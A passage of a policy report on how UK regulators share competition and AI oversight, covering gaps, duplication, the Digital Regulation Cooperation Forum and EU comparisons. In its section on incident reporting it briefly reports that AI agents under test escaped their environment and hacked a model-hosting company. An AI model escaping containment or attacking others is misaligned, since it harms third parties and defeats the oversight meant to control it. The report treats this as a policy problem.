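One regulator has already lost its competition powers. Monitor, which oversaw healthcare in England, gained them in April 2013. It had 35 people working on competition and related matters, but by the end of 2015 it had completed no Competition Act case. The Health and Care Act 2022 abolished Monitor, moved its work to NHS England and ended its competition role, while the CMA kept its own powers under the Competition Act. Parliament was encouraging NHS bodies to cooperate instead of compete, so Monitor's role ended because health policy changed, not as a penalty for neglecting the powers. The case still shows that a government can end the arrangement in one industry and keep it in others.

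The government plans to abolish the payments regulator, the PSR, next. In April 2026 it confirmed that it would merge the PSR into the FCA, and it introduced the necessary bill in May. MLex's *UK govt eyes competition, financial sector, regulatory reforms* (2026) lists the bill among 37 that ministers planned for the parliamentary session. The two regulators already share work, and PSR staff have helped the FCA investigate PayPal, Mastercard and Visa. After a merger, such cases would no longer be split between two regulators, and even more of the system's competition enforcement would sit in the FCA.

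The government's wider proposals concern market studies more than the Competition Act prohibitions. In January 2026, the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed removing regulators' power to force a market investigation. It also proposed that regulators could, by agreement, take over monitoring and enforcing the remedies that the CMA imposes in their industries.

Control over remedies might make regulators more willing to involve the CMA. Before 2014 they avoided references partly because they feared losing control of the outcome, and some participants in the 2024 review complained that the CMA had stayed too involved in supervising remedies, particularly in finance. But under the new system the CMA could refuse to start a review, so a regulator that found a serious problem would have to persuade a CMA with other priorities. This could matter even though regulators made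 only three references in ten years, because one covered the whole energy market and another covered cloud computing.

The CMA supports "the vast majority" of the package. The consultancy Frontier Economics also agrees with much of it, but told the government that the package's success would depend partly on how the revised arrangements with the sector regulators worked. The government has set up a working group with the CMA and the regulators to discuss those arrangements.

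In May 2026 ministers announced a Competition Reform Bill to carry out the changes. The bill would let regulators take responsibility for continuing remedies, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. Market reviews would generally take no longer than 18 to 24 months, according to Mondaq. The published summary of the bill did not cover every proposal. Keir Starmer's government, which had made the proposals, left office that year. On 30 October 2026 the government's website still listed the consultation responses as under analysis.

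A further consultation in July 2026 covered how the prohibitions themselves are enforced. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) describes a proposal to give companies that report a cartel immunity from damages claims. This could encourage more informants to come forward, and both of the CMA's latest findings in the regulated industries depended on informants. The government also proposed stricter conditions for collective claims that include every affected customer unless they opt out. If adopted, those conditions would make private claims a weaker substitute for public enforcement in industries where the regulator brings no cases.

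## Who oversees AI in Britain, and what do they miss or duplicate?

Britain has no general AI statute, so each of the 13 or more regulators with a role in AI uses powers that Parliament gave it for another purpose, such as protecting personal data or supervising banks. In competition law, legislation names the eight sector regulators that share powers and settles who takes a case when more than one authority could, but no legislation does this for AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that AI is regulated in the UK, "but only incidentally and not well". He said that very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI, except in fields such as medicine where safety is the main concern.

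### What became of the central function

The Conservative government set out this approach in a White Paper in March 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) describes its two main elements: principles that the government would ask existing regulators to apply, and new "central functions" to support them. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. They had no statutory force, so a regulator could give them little weight without breaking the law.

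*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment of the White Paper, argues that regulators working within their own remits could produce rules suited to each context. But the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* points out that the plan relied on every regulator to maintain its own expertise and keep pace with the technology. Since each regulator would look mainly at its own industry or body of law, someone at the centre also had to look for risks that fell between their remits.

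In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for a gap analysis to check whether regulators had the powers and capacity they needed. The committee also thought AI might require a better-developed central coordinating function, Computer Weekly reported. The government agreed to the analysis in February 2024, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, welcomed the decision in a statement carried by Wired-Gov. Shortly before that year's general election, the committee's final report, *Governance of AI* (2024), urged the next government to make the analysis a priority. By then the government's plans also included a central steering committee.

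Two years later, Clark's successor, Chi Onwurah, asked the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, whether anyone had completed the analysis. In the hearing published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that he had not seen a single review of gaps in AI regulation, and that the government had looked at one kind of harm at a time, starting with online safety. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed the gaps in their fields.

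In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but no single body coordinated them. Whatever remains of the central function is therefore not doing the job the committee wanted from it in 2023. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit, now gives regulators some support. It runs a fund to build their AI skills and has paid for work on how the ICO lets companies test new products under its supervision.

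Britain also lacks a law on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models. The new Labour government promised one in July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), but ministers had still not introduced it by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

### Who can do what

The table lists the main bodies. The figures in the last column come from a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, and a dash marks a body that did not give evidence there.

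| Body | Power over developers | Power over deployers | AI staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Yes, where they process personal data, including in training | Yes, where they process personal data | No figure given |
| Ofcom | Only if the developer runs a service that Ofcom regulates | Online platforms, search services, pornography sites, broadcasters and telecoms firms | About 60 AI and machine-learning experts |
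| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Only as employers or service providers | Employers, service providers and public bodies | £17.1 million for all its work |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Seldom, unless they carry on a regulated financial activity | Financial firms | — |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Yes, for breaches of competition or consumer law | Yes, for breaches of competition or consumer law | — |
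| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Only for products with a medical purpose | Limited, since other bodies inspect hospitals | — |
| AI Security Institute | None | None | — |

The AI Security Institute has no legal powers over AI companies and tests models only with developers' cooperation. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that if the institute finds a serious risk, it can advise the developer to reduce it but cannot insist. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that no other body in the world had comparable access to unreleased models, and that he saw no reason to change the institute's design. The access may well be exceptional, but a developer can withdraw it, and would have most reason to do so when it expected a bad result.

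The institute can examine a model but cannot act on what it finds, and it also works apart from the regulators that can act. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute described it as disconnected from regulatory action. Ofcom can fine a platform but usually has no power over the company that built the platform's model. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it has no powers over the upstream part of the supply chain, and that its work with the institute was very helpful for that reason.

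The two figures in the table show how unevenly regulators are equipped. Ofcom estimates that it regulates around 150,000 online services, and Breeze said it had the resources to keep up with AI. The EHRC's budget is frozen and has to cover every kind of discrimination, whether or not AI is involved. The government had said it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said nobody had done so with the EHRC. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* claims more broadly that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise, but it is hard to say how many without staffing figures from each regulator.

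### Sorting the gaps by cause

Three parliamentary committees reported in 2026 on how well Britain oversees AI. The table sorts the main gaps that they or their witnesses described. Several gaps have more than one cause, and for those the table gives the cause that would have to change first.

| Gap | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Nobody can insist on inspecting a frontier model or stop its release | Power |
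| Education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools | Power |
| No UK body regulates disinformation that is false but legal | Power, by Parliament's choice |
| Some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act | Power until 2026, duty since then |
| Nobody has to define acceptable risks or search for gaps across the economy | Duty |
| Financial regulators were slow to act on AI | Duty |
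| Too few people look for discrimination in hiring and public services | Capacity |

Most of the missing powers concern frontier developers. Of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November 2026, seven are of this kind. No authority can insist on any of the following:

- access to a model
- independent checks of a developer's safety claims
- controls on how a developer trains, contains and uses a model before release
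- evidence of safety before release
- reports of incidents
- a halt to deployment
- safeguards before a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download.

An eighth gap, the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, exists mainly because ministers have no duty to fill it, though they could publish risk thresholds without a new law. The other two gaps, weak routes to compensation and weak protection for whistleblowers, concern individuals' rights. Weak whistleblower protection also affects regulators, who will learn less about a developer if its employees are afraid to speak.

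The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO some power to check developers' claims. The regulator can require a technical report from an outside expert, at the company's expense, and compel witnesses to answer questions. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this would let it look "under the hood" at how developers build models and test them for bias. The powers were still coming into force in February 2026. They apply only where personal data is involved, so they might not cover a model that helps someone attack a computer network.

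Incident reporting became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament about several incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. He listed security advice, planned standards and funding, including a share of £115 million for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not mention any duty on developers to report incidents.

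Narayan pointed out that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This suggests that the precautions are already well known. But advice had not been enough to make some of the most expert organisations in the field, including the government's own institute, follow them. The planned response team would add capacity after an incident, but someone would still have to tell it that the incident had happened.

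A new law would not close all these gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. Ofcom's experience with online safety is a little more encouraging. Breeze said that the largest technology companies have a reason to comply because they have staff and investments in Britain, and that small foreign services are harder to deal with. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to such a service, but as of February 2026 it had yet to test that power. Restricting access would also do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

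A gap in oversight can remain after Parliament has given ministers the power to close it, as the law on chatbots shows. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that searches the live internet can therefore be covered, while one that answers only from its training may not be. Parliament gave ministers powers to deal with this in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but by October they had not used them, according to Rough. Oversight of critical third parties in finance also depended on ministers using a power they already had, until they designated the first suppliers.

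Narayan's evidence also shows how easily a legal requirement can be mistaken for a regulator's check before deployment. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system from deployment if they identified serious risks. He pointed to the legal conditions for making automated decisions about people. A company must meet those conditions, but it does not need a regulator's approval before deploying the system. In most other areas, Narayan said, regulators assess compliance after release.

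Gaps in regulators' duties are harder to see, because the law looks adequate. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the financial regulators were not "doing enough" about AI and criticised their "wait-and-see approach", according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. These regulators already had extensive powers over how banks and insurers use AI, but no deadline to use them. The FCA has since published the Mills Review and begun overseeing critical third parties, so the criticism may be less fair now.

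Regulators also have some duties that compete with protecting the public. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had asked regulators to explain how they would support economic growth, and had given some of them a legal duty to consider it. Malcolm saw no necessary conflict between growth and protection, since the ICO can help companies build privacy into a product early. But companies usually welcome advice more than fines, and a regulator with limited staff has to choose how much time to spend on each.

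The lack of capacity is clearest in discrimination, where the EHRC has strong powers but little money to use them. It has plenty to examine. For example, Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a November 2025 Home Office report. The report found that a facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%.

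Stephenson's other example was HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which had used travel data to look for parents still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases the system flagged, the parents had not left permanently. Some had flown out but come home over the Irish land border, which the data did not show, and others had never taken their flight. No sector regulator covers benefits or tax administration, so a parent who lost payments could not turn to one as a bank customer can. Equality and human rights law did bind the department, as it binds all public bodies, but no outside authority had enough staff to check the system before it reached thousands of families. A sector regulator with that job might have checked it, so a lack of staff was not the only cause.

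The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", and blamed gaps in protection on the number of regulators and the lack of a coordinator. This explains only some of the evidence. A coordinator could have carried out the gap analysis and could tell a rejected job applicant where to complain, but it could not give Ofcom authority over model developers or pay for more investigators at the EHRC.

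Coordination would help most where several regulators already have powers and none is in charge. Lord Murray, a member of the committee, asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC which of them was best placed to deal with bias in AI. Stephenson described the EHRC's powers and its shortage of money, Malcolm described the ICO's guidance and new powers, and Breeze spoke about transparency. None named a lead authority. In competition law, the CMA and a sector regulator have to agree which of them will lead before either can open an investigation.

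### The thinner evidence of duplication

Without a lead authority, several regulators could also pursue the same company, though there is much less evidence of this than of gaps. The three regulators who testified in February 2026 described areas where their work overlaps, but none gave a figure for its cost. This shortage of evidence doesn't show that duplication is rare. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was investigating whether existing law was sufficient to protect human rights, and an inquiry of that kind is more likely to find missing protections than duplicated work.

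Grok, an AI chatbot and image generator available on the social network X, is the clearest example of two regulators dealing with one AI system. In February 2026 Ofcom was investigating X over Grok under the Online Safety Act. One of its questions was whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy, which is also the ICO's responsibility. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the two regulators were working together. Neither witness said whether the regulators shared what X sent them or each demanded its own explanation of the same privacy risk. Separate demands would be duplication, while sharing may have left X with little extra work.

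Age checks also involve both Ofcom and the ICO, and here their requirements could be inconsistent. Ofcom requires some online services to establish which users are children, and some methods use algorithms. Checking age can mean collecting more personal data, so a service could satisfy Ofcom in a way that worries the ICO. Ofcom has published guidance naming seven methods that can be highly effective, and Breeze said that Ofcom worked very closely with the ICO to preserve as much privacy as possible. The two laws are in tension, but the evidence doesn't show that the regulators have given firms conflicting instructions.

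The ICO has run a *sandbox*, a scheme in which companies develop new products with a regulator's help, for five years, but it covers only data protection. Malcolm said that industry sometimes criticises such schemes because it wants answers from every regulator involved. The maker of a hospital triage tool, for instance, could settle its privacy questions in the ICO's sandbox and still have to ask the medical-device regulator about safety. A minister told the House of Lords that the government's planned regulating for growth bill would create sandboxes that span the whole economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

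Firms working with AI agents have asked for something similar. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators, said firms wanted coordination across regulators, and rules based on outcomes and tied to how independently an agent acts. These requests suggest that firms find the present arrangements awkward, but don't show why. The problem could be duplication, where a firm has to answer the same question twice, or uncertainty about which regulator to ask.

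Guidance also appears to be scattered. The ICO has to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and Malcolm saw this as a chance to bring together existing guidance from across the economy. A company that operates in several industries currently has to find and reconcile that guidance itself. The cost is likely to fall most heavily on small firms, which may have no compliance staff, but Malcolm did not estimate it. *Governance of AI* warned in 2024 that overlapping remits could confuse consumers, developers, deployers and the regulators themselves, but nobody appears to have tested that prediction since.

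Overlap can also benefit companies. According to Computer Weekly, Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told MPs and peers that regulators needed better ways to share information to stop technology companies from "forum shopping" or playing one regulator off against another. A developer might tell the ICO that it needs sensitive data to test for bias, and tell the EHRC that privacy law prevents it from holding that data. Each regulator could find the explanation reasonable if it did not know what the company had told the other.

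Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government has promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%. The target covers all regulation, so we can't tell from it how much firms spend on AI rules or how much of that spending is duplicated. A useful measurement would have to start with a single product. For example, a researcher could collect everything a bank writes about its lending assistant for the FCA, the ICO and any other regulator, and count the hours staff spend answering questions about the same risk more than once.

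## What can voluntary cooperation between regulators achieve?

British regulators have tried to coordinate their work on AI without waiting for new legislation, mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched it in July 2020, and the FCA, at first an observer, became the fourth member in April 2021. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, uses a news website to show why the regulators needed the forum. The banner that asks readers to accept tracking concerns the ICO. If a dominant platform designs the banner to keep readers' data away from its rivals, it concerns the CMA too. Scam adverts on the site can involve Ofcom, and adverts for unregulated investments can involve the FCA.

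The forum has about 20 full-time staff, according to the Institute for Government. The four members share the cost equally and lend specialists to its projects. (The ICO became the Information Commission in September 2026, but its functions are the same and its old initials remain in use.)

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has no legal powers. It states that it gives its members no formal advice or direction, and that each remains accountable for its own work. If the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom both wanted to investigate a chatbot, or if neither did, the DRCF could urge them to agree but could not decide which should act. The UK Competition Network is also a forum for discussion, but legislation governs which of its members takes a competition case.

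Members can still achieve a lot when they want to cooperate. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. The change could protect privacy but also harm advertising companies that relied on the cookies. The CMA investigated with the ICO's help on privacy, and in February 2022 it accepted commitments from Google. Diker Vanberg (2023), in *Coordinating digital regulation in the UK*, calls this a good example of cooperation, but notes that if the two regulators had disagreed, the forum could not have decided which should prevail. It also could not have made one share information with the other. Voluntary cooperation improved how the CMA used its legal power to accept commitments, but did not replace that power, which made the commitments binding.

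### Research and advice on AI

Most of the forum's own work on AI consists of research, events and joint papers. DRCF's *Annual Reports* lists papers on AI assurance (ways of checking that an AI system works as claimed), synthetic media and the adoption of AI. In March 2026 the forum published a paper on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One of its examples is a shopping assistant that could concern all four regulators, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). Such papers can help a firm work out which regulators to approach, but they aren't binding.

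For 2026–27, the DRCF (2026) plans to research consumers' attitudes to AI risks and review the regulatory measures for managing those risks. The review could provide part of the gap analysis MPs requested in 2023, at least for the areas the four members oversee.

The AI and Digital Hub tested more directly whether several regulators could give a company a single answer. For a year from April 2024, it offered free, informal and non-binding advice on innovative products that raised questions for at least two of the four member regulators. The maker of a lending assistant, for example, could ask about data protection and financial rules in a single application. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it.

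The Hub received 30 applications, according to DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). The Hub answered nine in full and gave partial help with eleven. The other ten did not meet the criteria or went no further for other reasons, such as the applicant losing touch. Firms accepted for advice waited between 93 and 169 days for an answer, against a target of eight weeks (56 days).

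Some of the delay arose because applicants often needed help working out what to ask. But the regulators also differed in how they approved advice and how much risk they would accept. They settled disagreements faster once they started sharing early drafts. The DRCF acknowledged that it had not yet achieved its aim of giving fully cohesive answers.

The Hub cost £1.27 million including set-up, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 firms it helped. That overstates the cost of a single answer, because the money also paid for designing the service, marketing it and publishing eight anonymised case studies for other firms to use. A permanent service would not have to repeat all of that work.

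In the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services' evaluation of the pilot, firms reported that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and saved time and money. One firm made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. The evaluators relied on interviews, documents and feedback, so they could not show how these firms would have fared without the Hub.

The number of applications is hard to interpret. It might mean that few firms have questions for several regulators at once, which would fit the limited evidence of duplication. But awareness of the Hub was low at first, and some applicants did not know the rules well enough to see where those rules overlapped. Most of the applications came from small or micro businesses, the firms least likely to have compliance staff who could answer such questions.

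The evaluators recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale and adding other services. The DRCF instead replaced it with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which focuses on chosen topics and relies more on webinars and "regulatory sprints", though it planned to keep some informal advice. The new format should reach more firms for the same effort, but a firm with an unusual product may learn less from a webinar than from an answer to its own question.

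The forum is also building a digital library of rules with the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, and received £800,000 for it in September 2025, according to DRCF's *News & Events*. The library would help firms find scattered guidance, but it would not resolve conflicts between different regulators' guidance.

### Personal AI agents in autumn 2026

Personal AI agents have since become a more urgent problem for the four regulators to coordinate on. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cheaper loan. It reads her emails to learn about her finances, searches the web, recommends a lender that pays the agent's developer a commission, and fills in the application. If the loan turns out to be bad, any of the four regulators might have reason to look into it.

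On 30 October 2026, the four DRCF regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators would work together as use of agents grew. They told developers that agents were not exempt from the law, but the statement gave the regulators no new powers.

On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI. Their letter set out what they expected of firms bringing agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that although some firms had engaged early and constructively, engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

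The regulators could make that complaint with confidence because they had compared their experiences. One regulator alone might not have known that a developer that had briefed it fully had told another regulator nothing. Elizabeth Denham, the former information commissioner, warned of this sort of behaviour when she said that firms could play regulators off against one another. But the forum could only ask developers to change, and its main means of pressure was to complain publicly to ministers.

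The members have stronger powers individually. The table applies them to the loan example.

| Regulator | What it could do alone | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Investigate how the agent used the woman's emails and require changes | A bad recommendation based on data that the agent used lawfully |
| CMA | Act if the agent misled her about the commission, or if its developer abused a dominant position | Harm that broke neither consumer law nor competition law |
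| FCA | Act against the lender, and against the developer if it carried on a regulated financial activity | A developer whose agent stayed outside the FCA's perimeter |
| Ofcom | Act if the agent formed part of a search service or platform covered by the Online Safety Act | An agent that belonged to neither |

Two of them had already acted on their own. In March 2026 the CMA issued guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. The CMA expects people to review an agent's performance regularly, including how it handles refunds and complaints, and to correct problems promptly (Reed Smith, *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*). In October the ICO secured changes to data practices from ten AI developers (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). This result is more concrete than anything in the joint statement, and the ICO achieved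 it alone by applying its own law.

None of the four regulators could approve or reject the agent as a whole. The FCA can refuse a firm permission to carry on regulated financial business, but that would not stop the agent from reading emails or booking holidays. No regulator could require a developer to brief all four before a launch, and none could order another to take the case.

People will also use agents to deal with public services, for example to claim a benefit, but Loosemore knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on this. The four regulators focus mainly on harm to consumers. The ICO could examine how a department uses personal data, but it is up to ministers to decide whether an agent may submit a claim and who must correct a mistake.

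### Sharing knowledge and confidential information

Regulators can cooperate without new legislation, for example by signing a *memorandum of understanding*, as the CMA has done with the sector regulators that share its powers. The CMA and the ICO updated theirs in May 2021, when they also published a joint statement on how competition and data protection law interact. Two years later they issued a joint paper on website designs that harm users. Joint guidance can spare firms from reconciling two regulators' views themselves, but it cannot change what either law requires.

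Secondments can help with less predictable problems. An Ofcom engineer working at the ICO for six months could show colleagues how to test an age-checking tool, and would know who to call at Ofcom when a new question came up.

Confidential information is harder to share than expertise. Regulators often use legal powers to obtain a firm's documents, and the law restricts what they may do with those documents. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, for example, the CMA may generally disclose confidential information about a business only for purposes that the law permits, and breaking this rule can be a criminal offence. The FCA's legislation contains a similar restriction. The exceptions, often called *gateways*, allow a good deal of sharing between public bodies, but each regulator has to check that a gateway covers the particular document and purpose.

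A memorandum can make these checks quicker but cannot create a gateway. If the CMA obtained a developer's test results during an investigation and found that the model misused personal data, it would need a legal basis to pass them to the ICO. Without one, the ICO would have to demand the same results itself. Firms might see this as duplication, even though both regulators would have preferred to share.

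Information that firms volunteer is easier to share. The DRCF is not a legal entity, so its *Call for Views*, a consultation on AI agents, told respondents that anything they submitted would count as submitted to each of the four regulators. This works well for opinions and published research, but a developer is less likely to volunteer test results that could lead any of the four to investigate it.

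### Regulators outside the forum

The forum's membership fits the lending assistant much better than the other two products in the example of the faulty update. The medical-device regulator, which oversees the hospital's triage tool, is not a member, and neither is the EHRC, which could examine discrimination by the CV screener. The maker of the triage tool might have had questions for the ICO and the medical-device regulator, but the Hub would have turned it away unless its product also concerned a second forum member.

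A regulator can join the forum only if it is an independent public body with statutory powers over digital services and its work overlaps significantly with that of the existing members. All four members must also agree. Diker Vanberg considers unanimity too demanding and would accept a simple majority. Critics have also questioned the absence of the Gambling Commission, and of the Children's Commissioner given the forum's work on children's safety online.

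Outsiders can attend quarterly roundtables and join particular projects. This may be enough to exchange research, but it is little help to a regulator that needs a decision on a live case. But adding members can slow a forum's work, as Cramer warns in *Collaborative Oversight*, which compares similar forums in Australia, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and the UK. If every answer from the Hub had needed approval from ten regulators instead of up to four, the delays would probably have been worse.

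The government has used a simpler method to reach more regulators. In DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, a joint letter from the science and business departments, ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. The DRCF has only four members, so at least 15 of the 19 are outside it. The plans could reveal which regulators lack staff or powers, but only if someone compares them. All 19 plans could also leave out the same risk.

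### Should cooperation be a legal duty?

The forum's lack of powers has worried Parliament almost from the start. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021) called the forum "a small step in the right direction" and proposed turning it into a statutory Digital Regulation Board. The board would have an independent chair and could resolve conflicts between its members, who would be legally required to consult one another and cooperate. More regulators would join, and members could share powers and regulate jointly where appropriate. Because the forum does not answer directly to Parliament, the report also proposed a new parliamentary committee to oversee this work. Diker Vanberg would go further by letting the forum choose a remedy and enforce it against a company, but expects the regulators to resist losing control.

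The DRCF told the committee that a new authority would create more bodies to coordinate and might duplicate scarce staff. The government rejected the board in March 2022. According to the House of Lords Library, the government argued that a body able to direct regulators could confuse their independence and accountability, and that ministers and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' remits.

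The government's objection is strongest where regulators apply different laws. A board that told the ICO to give way to the CMA might be deciding that competition mattered more than privacy, which Parliament may not have meant to delegate. The CMA makes no such choice when it decides whether it or Ofgem will take a competition case, because the same prohibitions apply either way. The objection is weaker against a power to name a lead authority, because the lead could manage the investigation while each regulator still decided whether the firm had broken the law that regulator enforces.

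Despite the dispute over the board, there was some agreement about legal duties. In 2021 the forum's three original members acknowledged that a voluntary approach might have limits, and suggested that the government consider duties to consult and cooperate. The government accepted that removing legal barriers to cooperation might sometimes require legislation. By mid-2022 it was planning narrower duties, such as requiring the ICO to consult other regulators when it considered growth, innovation and competition. Under duties like these, the responsible regulator draws on other regulators' knowledge but still makes the decision.

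Because the forum is informal, its members can start a project on a new technology without asking whether a statute allows the forum to work on it, and they have no reason to fear that another member will overrule them. In *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, Schlesinger and Kretschmer draw on interviews and contact with its staff, and conclude that regulators have shown they can work across regulatory boundaries and pool their knowledge. Four other countries have set up similar forums, which suggests that regulators find them useful, but at the time of Cramer's research none of the five had produced any joint regulation.

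A legal duty to cooperate would not by itself have made the Hub faster. Every regulator involved had to approve each answer before the Hub could give it, and that would have continued unless the law also let one regulator give an answer that the others had to respect.

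## How do the European Union and the United States divide AI oversight?

The European Union has settled by law many questions that British regulators leave to cooperation. Under its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, a central body oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities in the 27 member states oversee most of the AI systems that companies build with those models. The United States has no equivalent law. Its agencies apply older statutes to AI in their own fields, and in June 2026 the federal government began to restrict the release of the most advanced models.

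### One law, many enforcers

The central body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models against any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

In the EU, *market surveillance authorities* oversee AI systems. This type of body already checked the safety of goods on sale under EU law. Under the AI Act, these authorities can demand a company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone can complain to them, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

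The strictest rules for systems apply to *high-risk* ones. A system is generally high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety check.

| Body | What it oversees under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, and some systems that model developers build themselves |
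| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems |
| Financial supervisors | High-risk systems directly connected with financial services |
| Product safety authorities | High-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| Data protection authorities, or bodies of similar independence | High-risk systems for policing, borders, justice and elections |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI that the EU's own institutions use |
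| Bodies protecting fundamental rights | No enforcement, but access to documents they need for their own work |

The boundaries between regulators depend on how an organisation uses an AI system. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, makes financial supervisors responsible for banks. A financial supervisor would examine a bank's lending assistant, but the general market surveillance authority would normally examine an AI system that the same bank used to screen job applicants.

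In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together data protection authorities, recommended that governments put those authorities in charge of AI for policing, borders and justice. It also asked governments to consider them for other high-risk uses that affect personal data, in a statement quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). Governments could choose other authorities, but data protection authorities keep their powers under data protection law, so a company may answer to two authorities for one system.

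According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their precautions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team to 160 people by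 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

More staff might not help with the faulty update that marks down non-native English. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to firms that build on them, but only developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms that can spread through the supply chain. The AI Office could argue that biased scoring across many products is such a risk. If that argument failed, the Office might have no legal ground to make the developer correct the model, and the authorities for each product would have to deal with the effects separately.

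### Products that already have safety rules

Medical devices, lifts and toys had to meet EU safety law before the AI Act, and both laws apply to them. For some other products, including cars and aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The EU instead writes similar requirements into the laws that cover those industries.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from the first arrangement to the second. The maker of a factory robot will follow machinery law, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. This removes an overlap but will leave a gap if the Commission is late.

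Where both laws still apply, manufacturers can add the AI checks to the risk and quality procedures they already run, and one assessment covers both laws. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it can limit because product law gives equal or better protection. Until it does, manufacturers have to prepare for requirements that may not apply to them. The Commission must also publish guidance on avoiding duplication by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules apply to these products.

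### Following a triage tool to market

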